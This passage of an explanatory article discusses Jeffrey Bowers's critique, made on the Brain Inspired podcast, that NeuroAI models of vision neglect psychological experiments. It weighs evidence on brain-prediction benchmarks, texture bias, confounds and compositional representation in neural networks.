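# Jeffrey Bowers on the Brain Inspired podcast: why he says NeuroAI neglects psychology

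## Who is Jeffrey Bowers, and what is the complaint about NeuroAI?

Jeffrey Bowers is a professor of psychology at the University of Bristol and a critic of NeuroAI, a field that uses artificial neural networks to study brains and minds, and uses ideas from the brain to improve the networks. Many people in the field say that these networks are the best available models of human vision. Bowers objects that they say so without checking the networks against a century of psychological experiments on how people see. He made this argument on Brain Inspired, Paul Middlebrooks's podcast about neuroscience and AI. The episode, *BI 165 Jeffrey Bowers: Psychology Gets No Respect*, came out on 12 April 2023 and runs for just under an hour and forty minutes.

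*Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, a paper by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, prompted the episode and contains the argument in full. *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* put the accepted manuscript online in December 2022. The journal prints a long "target article" alongside short commentaries from other researchers. Those commentaries had not appeared in April 2023, so listeners heard Bowers's side before the modellers had published their answers.

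Bowers took his first degree at Toronto and finished a doctorate at Arizona in the early 1990s. His University of Bristol staff page, *Professor Jeffrey Bowers*, lists grants in the 2000s for work on speech perception and on how people produce words. In September 2017 he began a five-year project, funded by the European Research Council, that compared how people and artificial neural networks apply what they have learned to new cases. On the podcast he credits his team with all the modelling. Middlebrooks first asks, as a joke, why Bowers hates brains and artificial networks so much. Bowers replies that he is a fan of networks and wants to make them better models of the mind, which requires first knowing how closely they match people. Near the end he reports, with some surprise, that a network matched people well in his lab's study of words with swapped letters.

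### What a deep network is, and why anyone compares it with a brain

A deep neural network is a computer program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer below, multiplies each one by a connection strength (a "weight"), adds up the results and passes on a number computed from the sum. The first layer receives the pixels of a photograph, and the last produces a score for each possible label, such as "cat" or "plane". Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights. It starts from arbitrary weights, compares the network's output for a photograph with the correct label, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times, often with a million photographs or more.

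In 2012, AlexNet, a network of this sort built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet contest by a wide margin. Entrants had to sort photographs into a thousand categories. In the last contest, in 2017, 29 of the 38 teams were more than 95% accurate. Bowers and colleagues note that this matched or beat people's accuracy on the same pictures.

Neuroscientists had a reason to be interested in AlexNet, because the part of the visual system that recognises objects in monkeys and people also works in stages. Neurons in the first visual area of the cortex, V1, respond to edges. Further along, past an area called V4, is the inferior temporal cortex, or IT, where the pattern of activity distinguishes a car from a face whatever the object's size, position or angle. AlexNet is a convolutional network, a type whose layered design owes something to early ideas about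 the visual system. But its makers trained it to label photographs and didn't try to imitate neurons, so neuroscientists could ask whether that training had produced something brain-like anyway.

Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, ran an early and influential test. They showed two macaques 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, each for a tenth of a second, while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4. They then ran the same images through a convolutional network. For each recording site they looked for a weighted sum of the network's units that reproduced the site's response:

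$$\hat{r} = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the activities of the network's units for a given image, and $\hat{r}$ is the site's predicted response. The researchers chose the weights $w$ using some of the images, then used the same weights to predict the responses to images they had held back.

The network's top layer accounted for 48.5% of the explainable variance in IT (the variation left after removing each site's random fluctuation between showings), nearly double the figure for the best rival model. The layer just below the top best matched V4. Yamins and colleagues had used brain recordings only to fit the final weighted sum, not to build the network. Across about two thousand smaller networks they had tuned for the task, those that sorted objects better also tended to predict IT better (a correlation of 0.78). None of these networks was AlexNet, but they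 planned to try recent networks of that kind next. Comparisons like this grew into a research programme with a public ranking, Brain-Score, of how well networks predict recorded brain activity and behaviour.

### The complaint

Bowers told Middlebrooks that the claims that followed drew him in. He and his colleagues collect a number of them. For example, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues write in *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models* that deep networks "provide the current best models of visual information processing in the primate brain". Three other groups make much the same claim in papers from 2019 to 2021. Bowers and his co-authors acknowledge that all four groups also admit the networks are far from perfect, but they think the resemblances get all the attention.

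Bowers was struck that such papers cited few articles from psychology journals, and sometimes virtually none. On Brain Inspired, he asked how anyone can call a network the best model of how people see and yet "ignore a hundred years of research" by psychologists on the subject.

A reference list is only a symptom, since a modeller could cite no psychologists and still happen to build a network that sees as people do. The written version of the complaint therefore also criticises modellers for neglecting psychology's findings, so that nobody notices that current networks "account for almost no findings reported in psychology". It adds that they neglect psychology's usual method, the controlled experiment, in which a researcher changes one factor and compares the results. Many of the paper's commentators later agreed that psychology matters here.

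Bowers remembers psychology playing a larger part in the 1980s, when David Rumelhart, James McClelland, Hinton and others worked on an earlier generation of networks. Their approach was called parallel distributed processing, or PDP, because many units worked at once and each piece of knowledge was spread over many connections. Many of these modellers were psychologists, and they wanted their networks to explain psychological findings. One well-known PDP network learned the past tenses of English verbs, and its makers cared whether it made the same mistakes as children while learning, such as "goed". In Bowers's telling, the advances after 2012 came from computer science, and the people who then related the networks to the brain mostly tried to predict neural activity. Psychology contributed less, which left what he calls "the big empty space that I decided to walk into".

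Bowers praises PDP, but he was partly an opponent at the time. He was open to the rival idea that single units or neurons might each stand for one thing, such as a word or a face. His history is also a little too neat. The two generations overlap, since Hinton was a leading figure in PDP and an author of AlexNet. And the PDP modellers had less choice about how to judge their work. Their networks were too simple to recognise objects in photographs, and there was no ImageNet to compete on, so it was natural to explain laboratory findings. After 2012, modellers could instead point to a network's spectacular success at recognising objects.

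### "Psychology gets no respect"

The episode's title comes from late in the conversation, about an hour and 34 minutes in, when Bowers says that psychology "just gets no respect". Three minutes later Middlebrooks, who had thought of naming the episode "Deep Problems with Deep Learning" after the paper, suggests that phrase as the title, and Bowers agrees. The opening clip joins the phrase to Bowers's earlier remark about a hundred years of vision research, so it sounds like a verdict on NeuroAI, but in the conversation it leads into an argument about schools.

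Johnny has trouble reading. Researchers scan his brain with functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of neural activity, then give him a course of lessons and scan him again. The second scan looks different, and they conclude that the lessons worked. Bowers replies that they don't know that. A reading test would show whether Johnny reads better. If he does, his brain has certainly changed somewhere. A neuroscientist may want to know where, and Bowers says he would too, but the answer doesn't help Johnny, his mother or his teacher. Brain imaging and large randomised trials of teaching methods are both expensive, and Bowers thinks that funders who care about education should pay for the psychology.

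In both arguments, Bowers objects to people treating a brain measurement as the answer to a question it leaves open, and he suspects that brain data impress people more than behavioural data do. The reading argument is easier to defend. Reading is a behaviour, so it's almost true by definition that a behavioural test must decide whether it has improved. His further claim, that neuroscience has no part in designing the lessons either, does need evidence, and he offers none on the podcast. A discovery about the brain might suggest what to teach, even if a reading test still had to show whether the teaching worked.

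The slogan fits Johnny's case better than it fits NeuroAI. Vision researchers want to know how a system works on the inside, and recordings from neurons are evidence about that. Bowers objects to how modellers use the recordings. They score a network on its overall success across a large set of varied images, without changing one factor at a time to find out what the success depends on. Bowers and colleagues make the same objection when the data are people's choices. So Bowers would be satisfied by a controlled experiment on neurons, but not by an overall score for predicting behaviour.

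### Is it true that the field ignores psychology?

Bowers gives his impression of the reference lists without a count. Two papers from the field provide conflicting evidence. The paper by Yamins and colleagues fits his description, since none of its 37 references comes from a journal devoted to psychology. The closest are two articles in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, a review journal for both psychologists and neuroscientists, and David Marr's book *Vision*.

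Mehrer and colleagues, whom he quotes as an example of the "best model" claim, fit the complaint less well. Seven of their 52 references come from psychology journals. They chose the 565 object categories in their training set partly by using people's ratings of how concrete the nouns are, and they checked their networks against people's judgements of which objects look alike. One author works in Columbia's Department of Psychology and others in a Cambridge unit for cognition and brain sciences. Yet four of the seven references supply tools, such as word ratings and a statistics package, and only two report studies of how people judge or categorise objects. The charge of "almost no reference to psychology" is wrong about this paper, though the paper does make little use of the experimental literature on how people recognise things.

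The closest thing to a proper count of how often NeuroAI cites psychology covers the much wider field of AI in neuroscience. Fontaine, Gargiulo and colleagues (2023), in *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience*, searched 421 neuroscience journals for papers from 1970 to 2019 with an AI-related term in the title or abstract. They found 26,374, about 3% of the total, and ranked the disciplines that these papers cite. Psychology stays near the top throughout the period, both for the AI papers and for the rest of neuroscience. This is weak evidence against wholesale neglect, because a rank doesn't show how large psychology's share is. The sample also includes work far from NeuroAI, such as software for diagnosing brain disease, and leaves out conference papers, where much of the research on neural networks appears.

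Fontaine and colleagues were not looking for a retreat from psychology, but other results in their study fit Bowers's history fairly well. From the 1990s on, the AI papers drew increasingly on computer science, mathematics and engineering. The researchers who did the most AI work tended to be newcomers from those disciplines, and AI researchers' co-authorship became steadily more isolated from that of other neuroscientists.

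Elsewhere in AI, interest in psychology's methods was already growing when the episode came out. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, called in *Machine Psychology* (2023) for behavioural experiments on large language models instead of a reliance on performance benchmarks. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025), would rather borrow from the study of animal minds. They warn that tests designed for people can overstate or understate a non-human system's abilities. Bowers can accept most of that warning, because he is asking whether a network works as a person does, and tests designed for people suit that question. Neither paper is about models of the visual brain, so neither does much to answer his complaint.

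The experiment Bowers praises most on the podcast, and calls "lovely", came from researchers who work on networks themselves, which is awkward for his complaint. Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks identify objects by texture, whereas people go by shape. For a follow-up in 2021 they collected 85,120 trials from 90 people, ran a range of networks on the same kinds of image, and published the results at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. So at least some of the field was already running the kind of experiment Bowers asks for. But Bowers also wants modellers to take psychology's theories seriously, including models that cannot process a photograph at all, and the experiments did not persuade Geirhos's team to do that. In a 2022 article for the website Machine Learning for Science, the team reported that training on very large datasets appeared to work much better than imitating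 biological learning, and they did not conclude that modellers should build in more of what psychologists or biologists believe.

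## Does predicting brain activity show that a network works like a brain?

Brain-Score and similar tests provide much of the evidence that deep networks resemble the visual brain. Bowers thinks a network can do well on these tests while recognising objects in a way that no person would. Judging his claim requires knowing how researchers calculate the scores.

### How to score a network against a brain

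Brain-Score applies the method of Yamins and colleagues to any network that someone submits. It fits a weighted sum to some recordings and tests it on others. According to Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, the benchmark for IT compresses the activity of the units in each layer into fewer numbers, then uses linear regression to fit each layer to the neurons. Only the best-fitting layer is tested, and the score measures how closely its predictions match the neurons' activity.

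No model can predict brain activity perfectly, because recordings are noisy and one person's brain differs from another's. Researchers therefore estimate a "noise ceiling", the best score a model could achieve. One way is to measure how well some people's brain activity predicts another person's. If, for example, other people's activity predicts 10% of the variation in a person's scans and a network predicts 8%, the network accounts for 80% of the "explainable variance" but only 8% of the total.

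Representational similarity analysis, or RSA, needs no fitted weights. For every pair of images $i$ and $j$, the researcher calculates how different the two patterns of activity are, usually as

$$d_{ij} = 1 - r(a_i, a_j)$$

where $a_i$ is the pattern that image $i$ produces and $r$ is the correlation between the two patterns. This gives one table of distances for the network and another for the brain, and the RSA score is the correlation between the tables. A network gets a high score if the pairs of images that it treats as alike are the ones that the brain treats as alike.

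Both methods reduce the results for a large set of images to one number. When Bowers and colleagues wrote their article, Brain-Score measured the match to IT using five studies, which included three monkeys in total and two very similar sets of images. One of the studies had systematically varied the size, position and orientation of the objects, but Brain-Score averaged the results across these variations. The rankings could also be unstable. One network scored 0.783 on one set of V1 recordings, which put it in the top ten, and 0.245 on another, which put it outside the top 110.

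### Why a good score can mislead

Take an invented neuron that fires 10 times a second at anything shaped like a cat and twice a second at anything shaped like an elephant. A unit in a network ignores shape and responds to surfaces, giving 1 for fur and 0 for elephant hide. If $x$ is the unit's activity, the rule

$$\hat{r} = 2 + 8x$$

predicts the neuron perfectly on ordinary photographs: 10 for every cat, 2 for every elephant. Testing the rule on new photographs doesn't reveal the problem, because the new cats have fur too. RSA misses it as well, since the neuron and the unit both treat two cats as alike and a cat and an elephant as different. But give a cat an elephant's hide, and the rule predicts 2 while the neuron fires 10.

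Fur is a confound here, and the risk of confounds is Bowers's main objection to prediction-based studies. He and his co-authors borrow a comparison from Olivia Guest and Andrea Martin: a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock, though their internal mechanisms have nothing in common. To find out what a prediction depends on, researchers have to separate the confounded features, as in the example of the hide-covered cat.

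Bowers also complains that a score doesn't help anyone build a better model. On Brain Inspired, he asked what a modeller learns when one network scores 0.5 and the next 0.56. The second might make more use of shape, or it might not. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023), in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, share some of this worry. They want models to explain as well as predict, and they warn that rankings can turn science into "a spectator sport". But they also raise the possibility, less welcome to Bowers, that object recognition is too complicated for any simple, understandable model to predict well.

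Bowers also objects that the method shuts out rival theories. A model that can't take a photograph as input gets no score, however many experiments it explains, and modellers and psychologists disagree about whether it should get one. A model that does accept photographs can still rank low. PredNet, a network that learns by predicting what comes next, reproduces some human visual illusions but ranked 177th of 216 on Brain-Score.

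### Texture, pixels and backgrounds

Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made a picture of a cat with an elephant's hide using "style transfer", which redraws one picture with the surface texture of another. They used pictures like this to show that people identify objects mostly by shape, while networks trained on ordinary photographs go mostly by texture. One network labelled the cat an elephant with 63.9% confidence, and "cat" wasn't among its top three answers, which together took up 99.9% of its confidence.

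Geirhos's team then retrained networks on pictures in which texture no longer indicated the category, which made the networks rely more on shape. Bowers likes this example because the experiment showed what to fix, although he points out that children don't learn to see by looking at cats with a hundred different textures.

On the podcast, Bowers says that the networks at the top of Brain-Score rely on texture. In their article, he and his colleagues write more cautiously that most networks that do well on such tests rely on texture, but that it isn't clear whether the very top ones use texture or shape. One network they name as relying on texture is CORnet-S, which other researchers had called the best current model of this part of the visual system. The more cautious claim is enough for the argument, because a single high-scoring network that relies on texture shows that a high score doesn't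 guarantee human-like recognition.

Gaurav Malhotra, Benjamin Evans and Bowers (2020) deliberately added a confound to CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten categories (Bowers misremembers it on the podcast as 60,000 per category). The confound was a coloured pixel whose position depended on the category, so planes had it in one place and birds in another. A network could learn to use either the object or the pixel, and it learned to use the pixel, which people don't notice. When the researchers put the bird's pixel on a photograph of a plane, the network classified it as a bird.

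The network was not wrong to use the pixel, which was a reliable clue in its training images. The experiment shows that networks and people differ in inductive bias, meaning what they learn easily. As a remedy, Dagaev, Love and colleagues (2023) proposed using a small, weak network to find images that are suspiciously easy, then giving those images less weight in training. In *Clarifying status of DNNs as models of human vision*, their reply to the commentators, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues answer that this would fail in their own experiment, where 80–100% of the images carried the pixel. They also note that people rely on plenty of simple clues, so a good model should learn the right ones rather than avoid easy ones.

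Neither experiment compared a network with a brain, but Marin Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) did. They trained a network on photographs of objects with small patches of pixels added, again in positions that gave away the category, and used RSA to compare it with recordings from macaque IT. They could raise or lower the score by moving the patches. If two categories produced similar activity in IT, they could put those categories' patches close together, so that the distances between patches mirrored the distances between activity patterns in IT. With this arrangement, the network scored about as well as one trained on a huge set of natural photographs and then on these images without patches.

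This proves that RSA can give a high score to a network that works nothing like a brain. It doesn't show that published scores are misleading for the same reason, because the researchers used the monkey data to choose where to put the patches, and confounds in ordinary images are unlikely to match brain data so closely. But in unpublished work using regression instead of RSA, the team found that adding the patches raised the scores sharply wherever they put them.

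Malhotra and Bowers later reported, on a 2024 conference poster, that the Brain-Score benchmark's predictions for V4 and IT depend largely on the images' backgrounds rather than the objects. Biscione, Montero and colleagues (2026) cite this in *MindSet* as another example of a confound. If the result holds up, it is more damaging than the patches, because nobody added this confound deliberately. A network might share the brain's response to backgrounds, but that wouldn't make it a good model of how people recognise objects.

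Other findings also suggest that good predictions are easy to get. Bowers and colleagues cite work showing that untrained networks, which can't identify anything, often predict brain activity fairly well. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner found that networks predict visual cortex better when their activity varies along more independent dimensions, regardless of training. More dimensions give the regression more ways to fit the brain data. However, when Yaoda Xu and Maryam Vaziri-Pashkam ran RSA on brain scans of people looking at unfamiliar objects, none of their networks scored highly at any layer.

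### Language models and the price of Bitcoin

Bowers thinks the evidence is even weaker for language. Schrimpf, Fedorenko and colleagues (2021) reported that transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, predicted nearly 100% of the explainable variance in people's brain responses to sentences. Bowers and colleagues found in the appendices that the explainable variance was only 4–10% of the total in three of the four datasets. The networks also predicted activity outside the brain's language areas, in some analyses slightly better than inside them.

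When Middlebrooks pressed him, Bowers conceded that the networks don't cause the low ceiling. It reflects noise in the recordings, and a model that reaches it predicts as well as the data allow. But many different models might reach so low a ceiling, so "nearly 100%" sounds much more impressive than it is. The result for non-language areas is the bigger problem. Bowers recalled that Schrimpf's team gave "some explanation about semantics", presumably that other areas respond to what a sentence means. Middlebrooks suggested that language might be spread more widely over the brain than people assume. Either could be true, but then the score doesn't isolate what is special about the language system.

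Bowers also mentions a study that accounted for about 0.007% of the variance. This may be the one by Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2022), who compared the language model GPT-2 with scans of people listening to stories. Bowers and colleagues' article gives the correlation as about 0.02, "or approximately .004" of the variance. Squaring 0.02 gives 0.0004, or 0.04%, so the printed figure is ten times too high.

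Bowers illustrated how little a correlation can mean by telling Brain Inspired about a paper that predicted Bitcoin from the brain activity of a rat or a monkey. The paper, Guido Meijer's "cautionary tale" of 2021, actually found that the activity of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. Neural activity and prices both drift slowly, so each value resembles the one before, and two drifting series often rise and fall together by chance. Researchers can test whether something similar inflates the scores of language models.

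*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) tested whether language models' activity predicts brain activity better than decoys do, using three sets of recordings from people following natural language. Some decoys were random signals that drifted as much as the real ones. Others were the model's own activity shifted in time, so that it no longer lined up with the words. The model did not clearly beat both the decoys and a simple baseline in any of the 414 comparisons. However, only 35 of the 414 showed any positive correlation to begin with, so Jia hardly reproduced the strong scores that need explaining. In one of the three datasets, even one person's brain activity failed part of the test when used to predict another's. The study's design is a good way to check Bowers's suspicion, but its results don't yet confirm it.

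### Does scale solve the problem?

Modellers can answer the texture experiment by pointing to bigger networks. On the podcast, Bowers himself mentioned a transformer that relies more on shape, which he recalled as having about 20 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and being trained on perhaps 30 billion images. He seems to have meant a vision transformer that Google researchers described in 2023, which had 22 billion parameters and was trained on about four billion images. Bowers and colleagues acknowledge a commentary reporting that a transformer trained on that many images matches people's behaviour much better.

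Bowers answers that preferring shape to texture is only "step one". People use the overall shape of an object. Nicholas Baker and colleagues (2018) found that roughening the outline of a silhouette impaired networks' recognition more than rearranging its parts did, whereas people show the opposite pattern. Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2022) taught people and networks new categories that differed both in shape and in some other feature, such as the colour of one segment. People learned the shapes, but the networks learned the other feature, even when the researchers had first trained a network to prefer shape and then frozen 49 of its 50 layers. These experiments show that a network can prefer shape without using it as people do. They don't show that the largest networks have this limitation, because the networks tested were much smaller than the 22-billion-parameter one.

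Scaling networks up may also make them worse at predicting brain activity. Linsley and colleagues compared how accurately the networks on Brain-Score label ImageNet photographs with how well they predict IT. Up to about 70% accuracy, more accurate networks predicted IT better, and the best explained roughly half of the variance. Beyond that point, predictions got worse as accuracy rose. They found the same reversal when they tested hundreds of networks from a public library on a second set of recordings. In that test, 111 networks were as accurate as people and four were more accurate, but EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than people, predicted IT no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

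This gives Bowers only limited support, because Linsley and colleagues use the kind of regression that he distrusts. If a high score doesn't prove that a network is brain-like, a falling score doesn't prove that it isn't. For more direct evidence, they asked people to mark the parts of a picture that matter for recognising it, and compared these with the parts that most affected each network's answer. Here too, the most accurate networks had become less like people, relying more on things like backgrounds and watermarks. When the team trained networks to use the parts that people had marked, the match to IT improved, so this divergence doesn't seem unavoidable in deep networks.

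By 2026 some researchers in the field were complaining that the usual scores no longer separate good models from bad. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) compared 47 vision models with brain scans of ten people watching three-second videos. V-JEPA 2, a recent video model from Meta, ranked first. With regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did. Models with very different designs and training had nearly the same scores.

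Höfling and colleagues therefore added a harder requirement. Activity in one region of a person's brain predicts some regions of another person's brain well and others badly, and this pattern is very stable from person to person. A network layer that resembles the region should predict the same regions well and the same ones badly. Even top-ranked models often failed this test. It distinguishes models that had looked equivalent, but it still relies on correlations measured with uncontrolled videos, so a model could in principle pass it for the wrong reasons.

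### What controlled tests have found since the podcast

Bowers's group has built MindSet: Vision, a free toolbox of the kind of test it wants others to use. It provides images for controlled experiments on 30 well-known findings about human vision. In the March 2026 version, Biscione and colleagues ran nine of the experiments on 15 networks from six families: ResNet, ResNeXt, ConvNeXt, ViT, DeiT and FocalNet. At the time, two large ConvNeXts held the top two places on Brain-Score for both brain data and behaviour.

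The results were mixed. Like people, the networks treated a partly hidden shape as if it continued behind the object in front. They were also more sensitive to the features of a shape that stay the same from different viewpoints, such as whether a line is straight or curved. Most showed the Jastrow illusion, in which the lower of two identical arcs looks longer, although some put the size at ten times the true value. But they consistently failed to show the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter, and they weren't sensitive to how an object's parts relate. They were also far less accurate than people at naming altered drawings, which people get right more than 90% of the time.

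Three human-like results out of nine is more than the "almost no findings" that Bowers and his co-authors wrote of in 2022. That count may overstate how human-like the networks are, since the main results come from whichever layer showed the largest effect, and some of the similarities broke down on closer analysis. Still, as Bowers had predicted, the two top-scoring networks on Brain-Score did poorly on several basic findings. Brain-Score has begun to include images from psychological experiments, three of which are also in MindSet. Bowers and colleagues welcomed the first of these additions but said that Brain-Score would have to measure whether a model shows the effect of each manipulation, rather than average over the conditions again.

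Gene Tangtartharakul and Katherine Storrs of the University of Auckland gave 51 tests written for people to three vision-language models, which take in pictures and answer questions in words. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro between August and November 2024, and describe the results in *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025), which has since appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence*. Twenty-nine tests came from batteries that clinicians and researchers use to assess people's vision, and 22 came from MindSet. A clinician would call a patient impaired if they scored more than two standard deviations below the healthy average. Of the 50 tests where this comparison was possible, GPT-4o and Claude scored below that threshold on 18 and Gemini on 16.

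The models did slightly better than people at recognising objects, but much worse at simpler-looking tasks such as comparing the lengths of lines or telling overlapping shapes apart. This combination is extremely rare in people. The result supports Bowers's view that a system can name objects very well without the kind of vision people use.

The models' errors may not come from how they process images. In the University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study*, Storrs suggests that captions in the training data name many objects but seldom describe the exact size, shape and position of lines. Other researchers have found that in open models, the part that processes the image captures such details, but the part that writes the answer fails to use them. A wrong answer alone therefore doesn't show whether the fault is in vision or in reporting. The three models are also two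 years old, and their makers have replaced them, so the scores describe the AI of late 2024. Running the same 51 tests on current models would show whether the gap has closed.

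## Does Bowers think that vision and language need symbols?

The networks in the MindSet tests were insensitive to how an object's parts relate, and Bowers thinks fixing this may take a different kind of network. Middlebrooks introduced him as a longtime advocate of "symbolic cognition" over PDP. A symbol here is an internal item that stands for something and keeps its identity in every combination, as a word does in a sentence. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that thinking requires such items. Bowers agrees at least in part, and told Brain Inspired that explicit coding of parts and relations is "very likely an important component of human vision". For language, he argues instead that people have built-in tendencies to learn some kinds of grammar more easily than others. Those tendencies might or might not involve symbols.

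### The same "loves"

Bowers gives the example of the sentences "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". They mean different things, but "loves" means the same in both, and anyone who understands one can understand the other. His visual example is a circle on top of a square. A network could represent that whole arrangement with a single pattern of activity, unrelated to its pattern for a cube on top of a cone. In a compositional representation, the circle, the square and the relation "on top of" each have their own code, and the code for "on top of" is reused for the cube and the cone.

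This greatly reduces how much a network has to learn. With 20 shapes and 5 relations, a network with a separate code for every arrangement of two shapes needs 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000 codes, while a compositional network needs 20 + 5 = 25. But the compositional network also has to record which shape goes where. Similarly, if the codes for "John", "Mary" and "loves" are just active at the same time, they don't show who loves whom. Psychologists call this the binding problem.

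When Middlebrooks brought up symbols, Bowers talked about his old interest in localist coding, in which a single unit stands for one thing. The standard example is a "grandmother cell" that fires only for your grandmother. Localist coding is separate from compositionality. A network with one unit for "circle on top of square" is localist but not compositional. A network can also spread the code for "circle" over many units and still reuse it in new arrangements.

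Bowers also doesn't mean that people see by following step-by-step procedures. He said that coding parts and relations is not like long division. Middlebrooks asked whether the mind runs algorithms or has a "bag of tricks", a view he associated with the psychologist Gary Marcus. Bowers accepted both, saying that people can follow the steps for adding and multiplying and that the brain also has plenty of "hacky solutions".

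### A neural network with parts and relations

Bowers's favourite example of a model with explicit relations is itself a neural network, JIM, which John Hummel and Irving Biederman published in 1992. It implements Biederman's theory that people recognise objects as arrangements of simple solids, or "geons", such as bricks and cones. *Dynamic Binding* describes an early version. The network takes in the edges of an object. Some units respond to local features such as corners and axes of symmetry, and the network uses these to identify the geons and how they relate.

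JIM solves the binding problem with timing. For a cone on a brick, the units for "cone" and "above" fire together, and the units for "brick" and "below" fire together at a different moment. Bowers and colleagues credit JIM and its successors with explaining why people are so sensitive to how parts make up a whole, even though these models can process only simple line drawings. This success is less impressive because Hummel and Biederman built the relations into JIM, so the model shows that a network can use relations but not how a brain comes to have them.

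Geoffrey Hinton has been working towards a similar goal. He has tried to represent how parts fit into wholes, first with capsule networks and later with a proposal called GLOM. He wrote in 2022 that networks must do this to understand images as people do. Bowers admits he couldn't say much about how Hinton's mechanism works, but he likes that such a prominent network builder sees the same gap.

### Who notices a changed relation?

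The evidence that people code relations comes partly from Hummel and Stankiewicz (1996), in *Categorical relations in shape perception*. In five experiments, people learned a set of objects and then tried to tell them apart from similar ones. Some objects were simple figures made of connected lines. The researchers made one kind of lookalike by moving a single line from above its neighbour to below it, or the reverse. They made the other kind by moving two lines while keeping every such relation the same.

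The second kind differed more from the original, pixel for pixel, but people often mistook it for the original and rarely made that mistake with the first kind. If they remembered objects by the exact positions of their features, they should have found the second kind easier to reject. The effect remained when people could look for as long as they liked, and when the researchers trained them to spot the difference.

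Malhotra, Dujmović and colleagues (2023), in *Human Shape Representations Are Not an Emergent Property of Learning to Classify*, compared people with convolutional networks. The number of changed relations best predicted people's responses, while the networks were equally sensitive to every kind of change. Retraining the networks on objects that could be distinguished only by their relations didn't make them more sensitive to relations in general. Bowers said on the podcast that when the team trained a network on many relations but left one out, the network ignored the one it hadn't been trained on. He took this to mean that it had learned particular local features rather than the idea of a relation.

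A network can learn where the features of a familiar object usually sit without being able to apply "above" to parts it has never seen together. *A novel feature-scrambling approach* (2022) therefore may not be a counterexample, even though it reports that convolutional networks can learn spatial relations. Bowers and Guillermo Puebla found a similar limit with the relation "same". They trained networks to judge whether two shapes, drawn in several styles, were the same or different, and the networks failed on some styles left out of the training. *Visual Reasoning in Object-Centric Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports much the same for networks designed to pick out separate objects. These networks separated the objects well, but how they handled new images depended mainly on the objects' appearance rather than the relations between them.

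Malhotra and colleagues' own explanation doesn't obviously require symbols. They think that people use the image on the retina to work out what object is out there, and take a changed relation as a sign of a different object. A network can learn to label photographs without doing this, but other kinds of training might require it. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* describes networks trained on sequences of views and information about the viewer's movement. Without any training on the task, these networks matched people at judging three-dimensional shape, and predicted people's errors and reaction times. The experiments didn't vary the relations between parts, so the obvious next step is to test the networks on Hummel and Stankiewicz's figures.

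### Can networks draw a combination they have never seen?

A compositional representation should work for new combinations of features. Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested this in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* with variational autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short list of numbers and then redraw the image from the list. Some training methods encourage each number to stand for one feature, such as shape or horizontal position. Some researchers hoped that these "disentangled" representations would let networks recombine features freely.

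One set of images showed simple shapes that varied in five features. In the easy test, the researchers split each feature into three ranges, which gives $3^5 = 243$ combinations, and left one combination out of training. Every network could redraw it. In the harder test, they left out all squares on the right-hand side. The networks had seen squares on the left and other shapes on the right, but none could draw a square on the right. The less disentangled networks drew a blob in the correct place, while the more disentangled ones drew a different shape that they had seen there before.

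To test whether the networks had failed because they hadn't separated the features well enough, the team gave a drawing network the true values of all the features, perfectly separated. It failed too. This also counts against the idea that localist coding is enough, because a number that stands only for shape is close to a localist code (Bowers calls such units "grandmother like"). But localist codes may still help with some tasks. Montero and colleagues mention an earlier study, by Bowers and others, in which a network that recalled lists of words could handle new words only when it had developed units for individual letters.

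Bowers's lab later had more success with a different design. In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) used Slot Attention, a network that divides an image into objects and redraws each one separately. During training, they showed a pill-shaped object in only half the colours. On the missing colours, the network's error was 9.76, compared with 180.34 for a standard autoencoder. When the error is below about 20, the copy looks almost identical to the original.

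It did worse with a heart at new angles, perhaps because it had never drawn the dip in a tilted heart. So the researchers switched to shapes made of five squares, which have only straight edges and right angles. A simplified version of the network could now redraw familiar shapes at new angles, and even shapes it had never seen. But the researchers ran each test only once, and the network's internal code didn't generalize as well as its drawings. When they trained a second program to name the shape from that code, its accuracy fell from about 98% to 50% on the left-out combinations.

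Montero and colleagues concluded that separate symbols for each feature are probably necessary only for higher-level abilities such as reasoning and planning. This is a significant concession from Bowers's own lab, at least for the colour and shape of a single object.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* points the same way. Suppose that a network represents a red square by adding a code for red to a code for square:

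$$z(\text{red square}) = u_{\text{red}} + v_{\text{square}}$$

The 2025 paper proves that a network with this kind of structure needs to be trained on each colour and each shape in only two combinations to handle all the others perfectly. In its experiments, adding more varied combinations helped, while adding more images of the same combinations didn't. The code for red is the same in a red square and a red circle, so the representation is compositional, and it requires only addition.

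Addition stops working when there are two objects. A red square with a blue circle gives the same total as a blue square with a red circle, just as adding "John", "loves" and "Mary" gives the same total in either order. One remedy is to multiply each item's code by a code for its role before adding:

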